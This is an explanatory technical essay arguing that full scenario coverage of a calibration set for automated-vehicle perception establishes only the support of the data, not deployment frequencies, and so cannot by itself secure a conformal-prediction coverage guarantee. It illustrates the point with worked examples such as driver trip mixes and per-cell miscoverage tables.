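# Why scenario coverage shows the support of the data and not the frequencies

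## Background: coverage guarantees, operating domains and scenario catalogues

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For a system with machine-learned parts, such as an automated vehicle, "coverage" can refer to two different kinds of evidence in that argument. Scenario coverage is the share of listed operating conditions, or combinations of them, that appear at least a chosen number of times in the data. A coverage guarantee is a lower bound on the probability that a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers the system gives in place of a single one, contains the true answer.

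A developer can compute a coverage guarantee from a collection of labelled cases and justify the collection by pointing out that it contains every combination of operating conditions. This shows which conditions are present but not how often each will occur in use, and the coverage guarantee is an average over those frequencies. Most of the evidence on how serious this problem is and how to solve it comes from automated driving, where engineers have collected scenarios and measured traffic on a large scale.

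### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn any predictive model's output into a prediction set with a coverage guarantee. The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, has five steps, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) explains with an image classifier.

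1. Fit a model on one batch of data and leave it unchanged from then on.
2. Choose a score, a number that grows as the model's output and the true answer move apart. For a classifier this can be one minus the probability that the model gave to the true class; for a numerical estimate it can be the size of the error.
3. Take n fresh labelled cases, the calibration set, and compute the score of each.
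4. Sort the scores and take the ceil((n+1)(1-alpha))-th smallest as the threshold, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. Alpha is the permitted level of miscoverage, the probability that the prediction set misses the truth.
5. For a new case, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The resulting set contains the true answer with probability at least 1-alpha. If no two scores are ever equal, this probability is also at most 1-alpha+1/(n+1), so it is close to the 1-alpha target when n is large.

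With n = 99 and alpha = 0.10, (99+1) × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores. For example, a model might estimate the distance to the car ahead, with the error in metres as the score. If the 90th smallest error is 1.8 metres and the model next estimates 40 metres, the prediction set is the interval from 38.2 to 41.8 metres.

This interval works nine times in ten because of how the errors rank. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 known ones, its unknown error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places when all the errors are ordered from smallest to largest. The interval contains the true distance exactly when the new error is in one of the first 90 places, which has probability 90/100. (The "+1" in the formula is the new case itself.) This probability doesn't depend on how good the model is, although a poor model has larger errors and therefore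 a higher threshold and a wider interval.

A very small calibration set produces a prediction set that is correct but useless. With eight cases and alpha = 0.10, the formula sets the threshold at the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) adopts the convention that the threshold is then infinite, so the prediction set contains every possible answer.

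The exact form of "in no way special" is exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case in any way leaves their joint probability unchanged. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool, although these are not independent, since each draw changes what is left. As Angelopoulos and colleagues point out, all members of an exchangeable sequence have the same distribution. This is a demanding condition for a deployed system, because the next case on the road must come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration cases.

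### What the guarantee averages over

Statisticians call this coverage guarantee marginal because the 90 per cent is an average over the draws of both the calibration set and the new case.

The first of these depends on which cases happen to be sampled. Once the developer has her 99 cases, the true probability that her prediction sets contain the answer is fixed, but it need not be 0.90. If the cases are independent draws and the scores have no ties, this probability follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across possible calibration sets, with mean 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. A calibration set that gives true coverage of 87 per cent is therefore not unusual. More data narrow the spread, and Angelopoulos and Bates put the typical range at 0.88 to 0.92 for 1,000 cases.

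More data do not help with the averaging over kinds of case. Angelopoulos and Bates give the example of a population in which 90 per cent of people belong to group A and 10 per cent to group B. The prediction sets contain the truth for everyone in A and for nobody in B. Overall they contain it 90 per cent of the time, so the marginal promise holds in full, and it is worth nothing to anyone in B. Angelopoulos and colleagues write the general relation as a sum over K kinds of case:

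P(set contains truth) = sum over k of P(case is of kind k) × P(set contains truth, given kind k)

Split conformal prediction guarantees a lower bound on overall coverage, the left-hand side of the equation, but not on the coverage for each kind of case on the right. Guaranteeing coverage for each kind requires a different construction. The weights in the sum are the frequencies of the kinds in the distribution that both the calibration cases and the new case come from.

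### Operational design domain and target operational domain

In automated driving, one standard term for the conditions the data should contain is the operational design domain (ODD). This is the set of conditions in which engineers designed the system to work, for example motorways in daylight without snow. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), international standard 34503, provides a hierarchy of attributes for describing an ODD. Its branches include scenery, such as road types and junctions; environmental conditions, such as rainfall, illumination and the vehicle's data connection; and moving elements, chiefly other traffic.

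BSI (2023), the British standards body, defines the target operational domain (TOD) as the real-world conditions that an automated driving system may experience during deployment. The TOD therefore describes the place where the system runs, whereas the ODD is part of the product's specification. A shuttle bus whose ODD excludes snow may run in a town where it snows every January. Snow is then in the TOD but outside the ODD, and ISO calls for measures to deal with it, such as a fallback manoeuvre when the bus leaves its design conditions. An ODD can also include conditions that the TOD lacks, as when a vehicle that can handle tunnels runs in a town that has none.

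Both definitions treat a domain as a set, which can include or exclude snow but does not specify how often it snows. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues, 2025) also gives the TOD a probability distribution over conditions. The true distribution is unknown and has to be estimated from limited observation. The paper compares test data with deployment only where the TOD and ODD overlap, since the system is not supposed to drive outside the ODD.

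### From scenarios to cells

A scenario describes what happens under the conditions that an ODD lists. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) distinguishes scenarios from scenario categories. A scenario category is a qualitative description, such as "cut-in", which includes every situation in which another vehicle moves into the lane just ahead. A scenario describes one such situation quantitatively, with parameters such as the speed (100 kilometres per hour) and the gap (18 metres). It can also carry tags, which are simple labels such as "actor at left" for a vehicle that blocks a lane change in that direction.

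A scenario catalogue is a structured collection of such situations, built from expert knowledge, accident records and recorded driving. Regulators supply part of the content. In the preface to its list of scenarios, the French transport directorate DGITM (2025) describes European and United Nations rules as intended to cover the widest possible range of reasonably foreseeable situations in the ODD, with a core of about ten "essential" scenarios that testing must include. Recorded traffic yields far more scenarios. De Gelder and colleagues took drone footage of German motorways, treated each of more than 100,000 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under study, and automatically extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories.

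Speed, gap and rainfall vary continuously, so the number of possible scenarios is infinite. Engineers therefore divide each variable into a few levels, and each combination of levels is a cell. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues use a deliberately small example with five variables at two levels each: clear or adverse weather, highway or urban road, day or night, light or heavy traffic, and speed up to 50 or above 50. This gives 2⁵ = 32 cells, such as adverse weather on an urban road at night in heavy traffic at a speed above 50. Three levels per variable would give 243.

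General safety standards require a well-defined coverage of the domain but, as Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues observe, leave the boundaries between cells to more specialised standards or to expert judgement. The list of cells is therefore partly a matter of choice, and each cell still covers many different situations. For example, drizzle and a hailstorm both count as "adverse" weather.

### The two meanings of coverage

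The word "coverage" has two meanings, one from statistics and one from software engineering. In statistics, as de Gelder and colleagues recall, the coverage of a confidence interval is the probability that the interval contains the quantity being estimated. Conformal prediction adopted this meaning. In software engineering, coverage measures how completely the tests have exercised a program, for example as the share of its lines of code that ran at least once. Scenario-based testing adopted this second meaning.

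Scenario coverage and coverage guarantees are both expressed as percentages, but of different things. Scenario coverage is a percentage of the cells on a list. With the 32 cells above and a minimum count of one, a data set of 32 cases, one per cell, scores 100 per cent, whatever the traffic is like in the town of deployment. (Most measures of scenario coverage are finer than this.) A coverage guarantee of 90 per cent refers to a stream of cases, in which common situations count for more than rare ones because they come up more often. Neither figure implies the other. The 32 cases might yield a prediction set that fails on most real journeys, and a guarantee of 90 per cent can hold when half of the listed cells are missing from the data, provided that the same cells are missing in deployment.

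### Support and frequency

The support of a distribution is the set of cells with probability above zero. A cell's frequency is the share of cases that fall in it. Two data sets can cover exactly the same cells but have very different frequencies.

An office worker and a night-shift nurse drive the same road to the same town, and each logs 100 trips.

| Trips per 100 | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night |
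|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office worker | 70 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Nurse | 10 | 60 | 5 | 25 |

All four cells occur in both logs, so the logs have the same support, and both have full scenario coverage at a minimum count of one. If the trip takes either driver 20 minutes in the first three cells and 40 minutes on a wet night, the office worker's average is 20.6 minutes and the nurse's is 25. The office worker's log is enough to learn how long each kind of trip takes, but calculating the nurse's average also requires knowing how often the nurse drives in each cell.

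In the safety argument, the calibration set corresponds to the office worker's log and deployment to the nurse's. By convention, p_k is the share of cell k in the calibration set, and q_k, the deployment frequency, is its share among deployed cases. Weighting each logged trip by q_k/p_k would turn the office worker's average into the nurse's, and weighted conformal prediction applies the same correction to scores. The data set is representative of the deployment when the two distributions agree. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues take this definition of representativeness from ISO/PAS 8800, a standard on AI safety in road vehicles, which lists representativeness and completeness as separate properties of a data set.

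### Why developers would want the bound

A coverage guarantee is attractive in a safety case because little else can be proved about a neural network. Angelopoulos and colleagues name this as the main appeal of conformal prediction, because modern learning algorithms are hard to analyse directly and the method gives a formal finite-sample guarantee without such analysis. Suppose that a perception network outputs a region that should contain a pedestrian, and that the vehicle's planner stays out of the whole region. With alpha = 0.01, the developer can state that the pedestrian is outside the region in at most one case in a hundred, and can use that figure in a wider risk calculation, as she would the failure rate of a brake component.

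The guarantee depends on the assumption of exchangeability, and an assessor will ask what supports it. The developer probably already has a scenario coverage figure. Developers who follow the University of York's safety assurance guidance, *Defining operating scenarios*, define scenarios to cover the ODD and then check how much of it they have covered. Because the figure concerns the same data and operating conditions as the assumption, and may well be 100 per cent, it is easy to offer as an answer.

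## What scenario coverage measures

Every scenario coverage figure depends on a list of things to look for and a rule for counting them. *Situation coverage* (Alexander, Hawkins and Rae, 2015) argues that testers should measure how much of the range of possible situations their tests include, because an autonomous robot can get into a very wide range of them without close human supervision. *SCALOFT* (Proma, Hodge and Alexander, 2025) applies the idea to a drone that flies in a mine.

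According to de Gelder and colleagues, Alexander and colleagues wanted the measure to be a percentage, with 100 per cent achievable in practice. The number of kilometres driven can't be expressed as a percentage because it has no upper limit. Neither can the number of failures found, because nobody knows how many there are to find. A count has a reachable maximum only if the counting stops at some point, and stopping loses information about frequency.

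### Tags and scenario categories

The main measure that de Gelder and colleagues propose for a scenario catalogue pairs every tag L with every scenario category C. N(L,C) is the number of scenarios in category C that carry tag L. If the catalogue has ten cut-ins with a vehicle to the left, then N(actor at left, cut-in) = 10. The developer chooses a target count n, and the score is

Coverage(n) = [sum over all pairs of min(n, N(L,C))] / [n × number of tags × number of categories]

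For example, two tags and two categories form four pairs. If these pairs have 500, 40, 10 and 4 scenarios and n = 10, the capped counts are 10, 10, 10 and 4, so the score is 34/40, or 85 per cent. The fourth pair lowers the score because it is six scenarios short. The first pair adds the same amount to the score as the third, although it has fifty times as many scenarios.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on highD, a set of drone recordings covering more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six locations on German motorways. They used 18 tags, which describe the surrounding vehicles' type (car or truck), position, relative speed and manoeuvres. With ten scenario categories, this makes 180 pairs of tag and category. The table gives the number of scenarios in each category, the category's share of the total, and the count for its rarest tag.

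| Scenario category | Scenarios | Share | Rarest tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading vehicle cruising | 102,308 | 43.1% | 4,154 |
| Another vehicle overtaking | 40,307 | 17.0% | 1,151 |
| Overtaking another vehicle | 38,147 | 16.1% | 870 |
| Leading vehicle accelerating | 22,296 | 9.4% | 1,127 |
| Leading vehicle decelerating | 20,351 | 8.6% | 982 |
| Approaching a slower vehicle | 5,052 | 2.1% | 201 |
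| Cut-out in front | 3,069 | 1.3% | 95 |
| Cut-in in front | 2,992 | 1.3% | 161 |
| Changing lane with a vehicle behind | 2,156 | 0.9% | 12 |
| Merging into an occupied lane | 819 | 0.3% | 13 |

The smallest of the 180 counts is 12, so the score at n = 10 is 100 per cent. At n = 100, nine pairs have counts below 100 and the score drops to about 97 per cent. Eight of those nine are in the two categories where the vehicle under study changes lane itself.

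### What the cap removes

Cruising behind another vehicle is about 125 times as common in highD as merging into an occupied lane, yet both contribute equally to the full score at n = 10, because min(n, N(L,C)) equals n once N(L,C) reaches n. Multiplying every count above ten by 100, or cutting every count to ten, would leave the score at 100 per cent.

A higher n does not solve this. If n exceeds the largest count, the cap never applies and the score is the average count divided by n. Two catalogues with the same total then get the same score, even if one has equal counts for every pair and the other has nearly all its scenarios in a single pair.

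Plotting the score for every n gives more information. The quantity n × Coverage(n) − (n−1) × Coverage(n−1) is the share of pairs with a count of at least n, so the curve shows how many pairs are common and how many are rare. It doesn't show which ones, because swapping the counts of the most common and the rarest pair leaves the curve unchanged.

The table of raw counts contains the frequencies in the recordings (p_k), which came from six stretches of German motorway. The deployment frequencies (q_k) may be quite different. De Gelder and colleagues give more accurate statistics for each pair as another reason to raise n.

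### Time and actors

A developer who extracts scenarios from recorded driving also wants to know whether the extraction missed anything. For this, De Gelder and colleagues offer three more measures, which compare the scenarios with the recording instead of the ODD.

Time-based coverage counts the scenarios M(t) in progress at each recorded instant t:

Coverage(n) = [sum over all instants of min(n, M(t))] / [n × number of instants]

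At n = 1, this is the share of recorded time during which at least one scenario is under way. In highD it was about 75 per cent. During the other quarter, either no other vehicle was in view or none matched any of the ten descriptions. De Gelder and colleagues note that adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle" (the ego vehicle is the one under study) would raise the figure to 100 per cent.

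Actor-based coverage is the share of relevant road users that take part in at least one scenario. The developer decides which road users are relevant, for example every vehicle that comes within a given distance. In highD, the score was 100 per cent for vehicles in the same lane and at most 10 metres ahead. It fell for larger distances, partly because the second vehicle ahead in a traffic jam can be close without playing a main part in any scenario. It also fell substantially when the area included neighbouring lanes. The last measure takes the share of each relevant road user's time near the vehicle under study during which it belongs to a scenario, and averages these shares. A vehicle that drives close by for a minute but belongs to a scenario only once it is far away lowers this average.

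Time-based coverage comes closest to measuring frequency because it weights each situation by its share of the recording. But it pools all the categories, so a score of 75 per cent could come from any split of the covered time between cruising and merging. It also counts only recorded time.

### Combinations of conditions

The tag-based measure checks each tag against each category, but not whether several tags occur together. A catalogue may contain cut-ins at night and cut-ins in rain without a cut-in on a rainy night. Software testers have a standard measure for such gaps. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* defines it, for a given set of t variables, as the proportion of all possible combinations of their values that occur in at least one test. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei show in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* how to compute it for any set of tests,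 even one that was not designed to cover combinations.

The five two-level variables from the background section illustrate how much depends on t. They form ten pairs of variables with four settings each, so there are 40 two-way settings. These six cases contain all of them:

| Weather | Road | Time | Traffic | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Highway | Day | Light | Up to 50 |
| Adverse | Urban | Night | Heavy | Up to 50 |
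| Adverse | Urban | Night | Light | Up to 50 |
| Adverse | Highway | Day | Heavy | Above 50 |
| Clear | Urban | Day | Heavy | Above 50 |
| Clear | Highway | Night | Light | Above 50 |

Two-way coverage is therefore 100 per cent. Three-way coverage is 68 per cent (54 of 80 settings), and four-way coverage is 36 per cent. Only six of the 32 full cells (19 per cent) appear. An assessor who reads that a data set contains "all combinations" needs to know the value of t.

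A covering array is a set of tests that contains every t-way setting at least once. Training slides from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, contrast it with the orthogonal array of classical experimental design, in which each combination occurs the same number of times. Orthogonal arrays therefore control frequencies, but they make them all equal, while in traffic some combinations are more common than others. They also do not exist for every set of variables, whereas covering arrays do.

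The slides add that a software test typically either passes or fails, and that interactions between variables affect which path the program takes. "At least once" is a sensible rule under these conditions, because one test is enough to find a fault that a combination always triggers. A perception network's error, however, varies from case to case within the same cell, so a single case gives little information about it.

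NIST describes the combinatorial measures as useful for estimating the risk that remains after testing. The unweighted share of missing settings can only be a rough guide to that risk, because a missing setting lowers the score by the same amount whether it occurs daily or once in ten years.

### Coverage and exposure as separate metrics

Researchers in automated driving already treat presence and frequency as different quantities. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (De Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) sorts the metrics in the literature into six types: completeness, criticality, coverage, diversity, exposure and complexity. Exposure is the likelihood of encountering a scenario, which engineers estimate from driving data. In the safety case that the paper describes, coverage helps justify the claim that testing reached all relevant operating contexts,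 while exposure can supply the weights in a risk calculation.

The overview also groups coverage metrics by the two requirements from 2015. Some of the metrics that fail them change when some parameter values become more frequent in the data. Two examples are the uncertainty of an estimated probability density and the divergence between a density estimated from all the data and one estimated from only part of it. Both can range from zero to infinity, so it is hard to say what value would be good enough. A drawback of requiring a percentage with a reachable maximum is that it rules out measures that track the shape of the distribution.

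De Gelder, Singh and colleagues warn that making a scenario set more diverse may make it less representative if rare cases come to dominate it. Increasing coverage can have the same effect. If a developer stages 500 drives on wet nights to fill an empty cell, the coverage score rises, but the data may move further from the mix of conditions in deployment.

### Coverage weighted by probability

Some measures do combine coverage with frequency, and they are the hardest case for the claim that coverage shows only support. Weissensteiner and Stettinger (2024), in *Explainable Safety Argumentation for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles*, build on a method from the previous year that gives each test value a weight. A scenario parameter, such as the speed of a crossing car, has a probability density f. The developer divides its range into intervals and picks one test value to stand for each. A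 test value that stands for the interval from a to b contributes

P(a ≤ X ≤ b) = integral of f(x) from a to b

These contributions determine the weight of each concrete scenario, and the weights add up to a coverage figure for the ODD. The developer can set a threshold for this figure, such as 99.73 per cent, the share of a normal distribution within three standard deviations of the mean.

This figure depends on frequency only because the developer has put f into the calculation. Weissensteiner and Stettinger took their densities from recorded traffic at one intersection, using the speed, heading, lateral position and start time of other road users. With these densities, the method needed 83 and 76 per cent fewer test cases for two types of scenario than it would with uniform densities to reach the same precision. They also caution that poor prior information could misdirect the testing,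 and that a growing number of automated vehicles could change the distributions.

The two drivers from the background section show what happens when the density is wrong. Suppose a catalogue contains dry days and wet days but no nights. Its unweighted scenario coverage is two cells out of four, or 50 per cent. Its coverage is 70 + 12 = 82 per cent when weighted by the office worker's trips, and 10 + 5 = 15 per cent when weighted by the nurse's. The catalogue is the same in both calculations and contains no information about which weights are right.

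Weighted coverage of 100 per cent gives no more information about frequencies than unweighted coverage of 100 per cent. If every cell has a test that counts towards coverage, the weights add up to one for the office worker, the nurse and anyone else, because the probabilities of all cells always sum to one.

Weights for single parameters do not determine the weights of combinations either. De Gelder, Singh and colleagues point out that the earlier version of the method considers each continuous parameter individually. If it rains on 20 per cent of trips and 20 per cent of trips take place at night, rainy nights could make up anything from 0 to 20 per cent of trips. Assuming independence would give 4 per cent. Weissensteiner and Stettinger partly fix this by using a joint density for lateral position and heading, which were highly correlated at the intersection they studied.

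### The choice of list and bins

These scores depend on what the developer puts on the list and how finely she divides it. None of the 18 tags in the highD experiment refers to weather, lighting or road layout, so the full score doesn't measure coverage of them. Broad categories can also inflate a score. De Gelder and colleagues observe that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would be enough for full time-based coverage, even if the scenarios left out the path of an important road user.

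The width of the bins matters just as much. Suppose a developer has one case in each of the 32 cells, so her coverage is 100 per cent. If she adds a sixth two-level variable, such as wet or dry road, the same 32 cases cover at most 50 per cent of the cells. If she instead divides each of the five variables into three levels, they cover at most 13 per cent.

Weissensteiner and Stettinger give the example of one company that claims total coverage after coarse testing and another that claims nearly total coverage after much finer testing. The first company scores higher even though its evidence is weaker. Weissensteiner and Stettinger therefore add a second criterion, the variance within each interval, which is larger when one test value represents a wide range. Their illustrative rule combines coverage with a residual risk derived from this variance. At a residual risk of 0.02, the rule requires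 coverage of at least 93.3 per cent, and it requires more when testing is coarser.

A low score can be misleading too. Some pairs hardly ever occur, such as a cut-in on a single-lane road, and some are irrelevant, such as rain inside a tunnel. An empty cell is a reason to investigate but may not be a defect in the data.

Recent tools have made it faster to fill in the list. *SCOUT* (Yildiz, Thornton and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford University and the vehicle developer Nuro, used 90,000 short scenes from a fleet of automated vehicles. A small neural network predicts which of 68 types of traffic conflict are present in each scene. It learned from labels produced by a larger vision-language model, and it takes about 7 seconds per scene, compared with 69 seconds for the larger model and 10 to 15 minutes for a person. Its average F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases,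 was 0.80 out of 1.

Counts of these labels are not deployment frequencies. In the pipeline that Yildiz and colleagues describe, software extracts a scene from the raw footage only if an "interesting event" occurs, so the total leaves out uneventful driving. Labelling errors can also make rare cells look full. If a conflict occurs in 9 of 90,000 scenes and the network wrongly reports it in one scene per thousand, about 90 false labels will put the cell well above a minimum count of ten.

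Developers can also create the missing cases. *Scenario Coverage* (Bonny, Yildiz and Roy-Singh, 2026) shows a synthetic scene that Nuro generated from a plain-language description to fill a gap in coverage. Such scenes can cover a cell that the fleet has never encountered, but the developer chooses how many to generate, so their number doesn't reflect how often the case occurs in traffic.

### What full coverage does establish

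The most direct use of scenario coverage is to find missing cells, so that a developer knows what to record or simulate next. It is less clear whether it also makes testing better at finding faults. *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* compared situation coverage with randomly generated tests on a simple simulated vehicle with planted faults, and found similar performance, with a very slight advantage for situation coverage. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, ran a similar comparison at a simulated road junction and found no advantage. Both studies tested particular implementations in simulation, so they do not settle the question for other systems.

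Scenario coverage also matters for a coverage guarantee, because reweighting by q_k/p_k is possible only if p_k is above zero wherever q_k is. If wet nights make up 3 per cent of deployed cases and the calibration set has none, no weight can replace the missing scores. Full scenario coverage of the calibration set prevents this for every listed cell, and a minimum count above one also ensures that no listed cell depends on a single case.

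This holds only if the measure counts full cells. The six cases in the table above have complete two-way coverage but leave 26 of the 32 cells empty. The list must also include every cell that occurs in deployment. Developers usually derive the list from the ODD, but the deployed cases come from the TOD. De Gelder and colleagues leave for future research how to measure the extent to which one covers the other.

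## Why full scenario coverage leaves the bound open

Suppose the developer's list contains every cell that will occur in deployment and her calibration set has cases in all of them. She runs split conformal prediction with alpha = 0.10 and argues that, because the calibration data cover all operating conditions, the prediction sets will miss the truth in at most 10 per cent of deployed cases. This conclusion does not follow, even if her scenario coverage figure and her threshold are both correct.

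### The argument in three premises

1. The safety case needs the average miscoverage over deployed cases.
2. This average is the sum of q_k r_k over all cells, where r_k is the miscoverage in cell k at the chosen threshold.
3. Full scenario coverage establishes only that every p_k is above zero.

Deployed miscoverage can therefore lie anywhere between the smallest and the largest r_k.

A safety case needs an average over deployed cases because the figure must be a failure rate in use to enter a wider risk calculation. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) builds a safety argument on such a rate, the probability that a classifier mislabels the next random input. The paper defines this rate as an integral over all possible inputs, with each input that causes an error weighted by its probability in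 operation. Software engineers call these probabilities the operational profile. The coverage guarantee is also an average, but over the mix of conditions in the calibration data, so it is the wrong average for the risk calculation if deployment has a different mix.

The sum in the second premise is the identity from the background section, written for misses instead of hits. It applies once calibration has fixed the threshold. Each cell then has its own miscoverage r_k, and two averages matter:

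miscoverage in the catalogue = sum over k of p_k r_k

miscoverage in deployment = sum over k of q_k r_k

Calibration controls only the first of these, by setting the threshold so that the sum computed with the catalogue's shares is about 10 per cent.

Full scenario coverage requires every p_k to be positive but does not constrain the q_k. The deployed figure is therefore an average of the r_k with unknown weights q_k. It is close to the smallest r_k if nearly all deployed cases fall in the easiest cell, close to the largest if nearly all fall in the hardest, and can take any value in between. The frequencies matter unless the r_k are all equal or a separate guarantee holds in every cell.

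This calculation is generous to the developer, because it takes each r_k to be the same in the catalogue as on the road.

### Four cells and three mixes

In the following example, a perception system has a miscoverage of 1 per cent on dry days and 30 per cent on wet nights. The catalogue gives all four cells the same share. The office worker's trips are those from the background section. The recovery service sends trucks to stranded cars, mostly in bad weather and after dark.

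| | Dry day | Dry night | Wet day | Wet night | Average miscoverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage in the cell (r_k) | 1% | 4% | 5% | 30% | |
| Share in the catalogue | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10.0% |
| Share for the office worker | 70% | 15% | 12% | 3% | 2.8% |
| Share for the recovery service | 10% | 20% | 20% | 50% | 16.9% |

All three mixes have full scenario coverage and use the same model, sensors and threshold. The system misses the truth in exactly the target 10 per cent of cases for the catalogue, less than a third of that for the office worker, and 16.9 per cent for the recovery service. Wet nights account for 15 of those 16.9 percentage points.

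A deployed rate close to the target doesn't prove that the catalogue is representative, because differences in frequency can cancel out in the average. The night-shift nurse from the background section drives 10, 60, 5 and 25 per cent of her trips in the four cells. Three of her four shares are far from the catalogue's, but the differences nearly cancel out, and her deployed rate is 10.25 per cent.

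The r_k themselves depend on the catalogue, because the catalogue determines the threshold. Angelopoulos and colleagues illustrate this with two groups, one of which tends to have much lower scores. If that group is over-represented in the calibration data, the threshold is too low for the deployed mix.

The effect can be large. Suppose the threshold in the table is 1.8 metres and the errors within each cell follow an exponential distribution. If the developer calibrates on the office worker's trips instead of the equal-share catalogue, a threshold of about 1.1 metres is enough to bring average miscoverage to 10 per cent. Miscoverage then rises to about 6 per cent on dry days, 14 per cent on dry nights, 17 per cent on wet days and 49 per cent on wet nights. The recovery service's average rises to 31 per cent, although the calibration set still has 100 per cent scenario coverage.

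### How far the average can move

It is possible to limit the gap between the two averages if one knows how far apart the two sets of shares are. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

D = ½ × sum over k of |q_k − p_k|

D is zero when the two distributions have the same share in every cell and one when they have no cell in common. It is also the total share that would have to move between cells to make the catalogue match the deployment. For the recovery service, 15 percentage points would have to move to wet nights from dry days, 5 from dry nights and 5 from wet days, so D = 0.25.

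Moving a small share from one cell to another changes the average by that share times the difference between the two cells' miscoverage. No such difference can exceed the gap between the largest and the smallest r_k. At a fixed threshold, this gives

|miscoverage in deployment − miscoverage in the catalogue| ≤ D × (largest r_k − smallest r_k) ≤ D

For the recovery service, the first limit is 0.25 × 29 = 7.25 percentage points, and the actual gap is 6.9. The two are close because all of the moved share ends up in the worst cell and most of it comes from the best. For the office worker, D is 0.45 and the limit is about 13 points, while the actual gap is 7.2 points in the favourable direction. A developer who does not know the r_k has only the cruder limit D, which is 25 points for the recovery service and 45 for the office worker.

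Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a much more general version, which makes no assumption about the joint distribution of the cases. Let Z be the sequence of the n calibration cases followed by the new case, and let Z^i be the same sequence after the new case has swapped places with the i-th calibration case. For ordinary, unweighted conformal prediction, the loss of coverage relative to 1−alpha is at most

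[sum over i of the total variation distance between Z and Z^i] / (n+1)

If the cases are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing and the loss is zero. If they are independent but come from different distributions, the loss is at most about twice the average distance between a calibration case and the new one. The factor of two arises because a swap alters two places in the sequence. When all calibration cases come from a single distribution, as in the four-cell example, the factor is unnecessary, and *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) bounds the loss by the distance alone.

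Some differences between catalogue and deployment are harmless. Barber and colleagues show that comparing the scores is enough, and the distance between scores is often much smaller than the distance between full cases. For example, a change in the colour of road signs does not matter if it does not change the distribution of the model's errors. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distribution curves, which generally gives a tighter limit. In one of its examples, the permitted loss under the total variation limit approaches 2, which is useless because a probability cannot fall by more than 1.

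All of these limits require some knowledge of deployment, and equal support provides almost none. For a given catalogue, D can be arbitrarily close to 1 minus the smallest p_k, since deployment might fall almost entirely in the catalogue's rarest cell. A catalogue of 10,000 cases with a minimum count of ten per cell may have a smallest share of 0.001, so D could be almost 0.999. Equal shares are the most favourable case, but even then D can approach 0.75 with four cells and 0.97 with 32. Dividing the domain more finely therefore makes scenario coverage more informative but weakens this limit. With 32 cells, 10 per cent plus 97 points exceeds 100 per cent, so the limit rules out nothing.

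Barber and colleagues call their result meaningless when the distance is very large. They advise using it when the user has some prior knowledge of how the data depart from exchangeability.

### Collecting more data

A larger catalogue makes the developer more certain of a miscoverage rate that doesn't apply to her deployment. Going from 99 to 9,999 independent calibration cases shrinks the standard deviation of the true miscoverage on the catalogue's own mix from about 3 percentage points to about 0.3. If the catalogue keeps its equal shares, the recovery service's miscoverage settles at 16.9 per cent, which is about two standard deviations from the target with 99 cases and 23 with 9,999.

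Survey statisticians call this the big data paradox, a name Xiao-Li Meng introduced in 2018. As a biased sample gets larger, its error grows relative to the standard error given by the usual formula. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) derives that, for a close election, this ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size, n. The derivation assumes that the sample is a constant fraction of the population and that the correlation between responding and voting intention is nonzero and does not depend on n.

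*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found the effect in practice by comparing surveys with official vaccination records. The smallest survey, by Axios and Ipsos, had 95 per cent confidence intervals that contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves. The far larger survey by Delphi and Facebook had intervals so narrow that they had practically no chance of containing it. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar contrast for India in 2021. A survey with a median sample of 25,000 had an average error of 37 per cent, compared with 14 per cent for one with a median sample of 2,700.

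More data do improve the estimates of the individual r_k. With 2,500 wet nights, the 30 per cent figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points. The developer could then work out the deployed miscoverage for any mix of conditions, but she would still need to get the mix from another source.

### Oversampling hard cases

Developers often fill a catalogue with difficult situations and regard the resulting bound as conservative. At a given threshold, it is conservative exactly when

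sum over k of (p_k − q_k) r_k ≥ 0

The proportion of wet nights is more than eight times as high in the equal-share catalogue as in the office worker's trips. For the office worker's deployment, the sum is +7.2 percentage points and the bound is safe. For the recovery service, the same catalogue gives −6.9 points. The developer knows the p_k and can estimate the r_k, but she can't determine the sign of the sum without the q_k, or at least limits on them.

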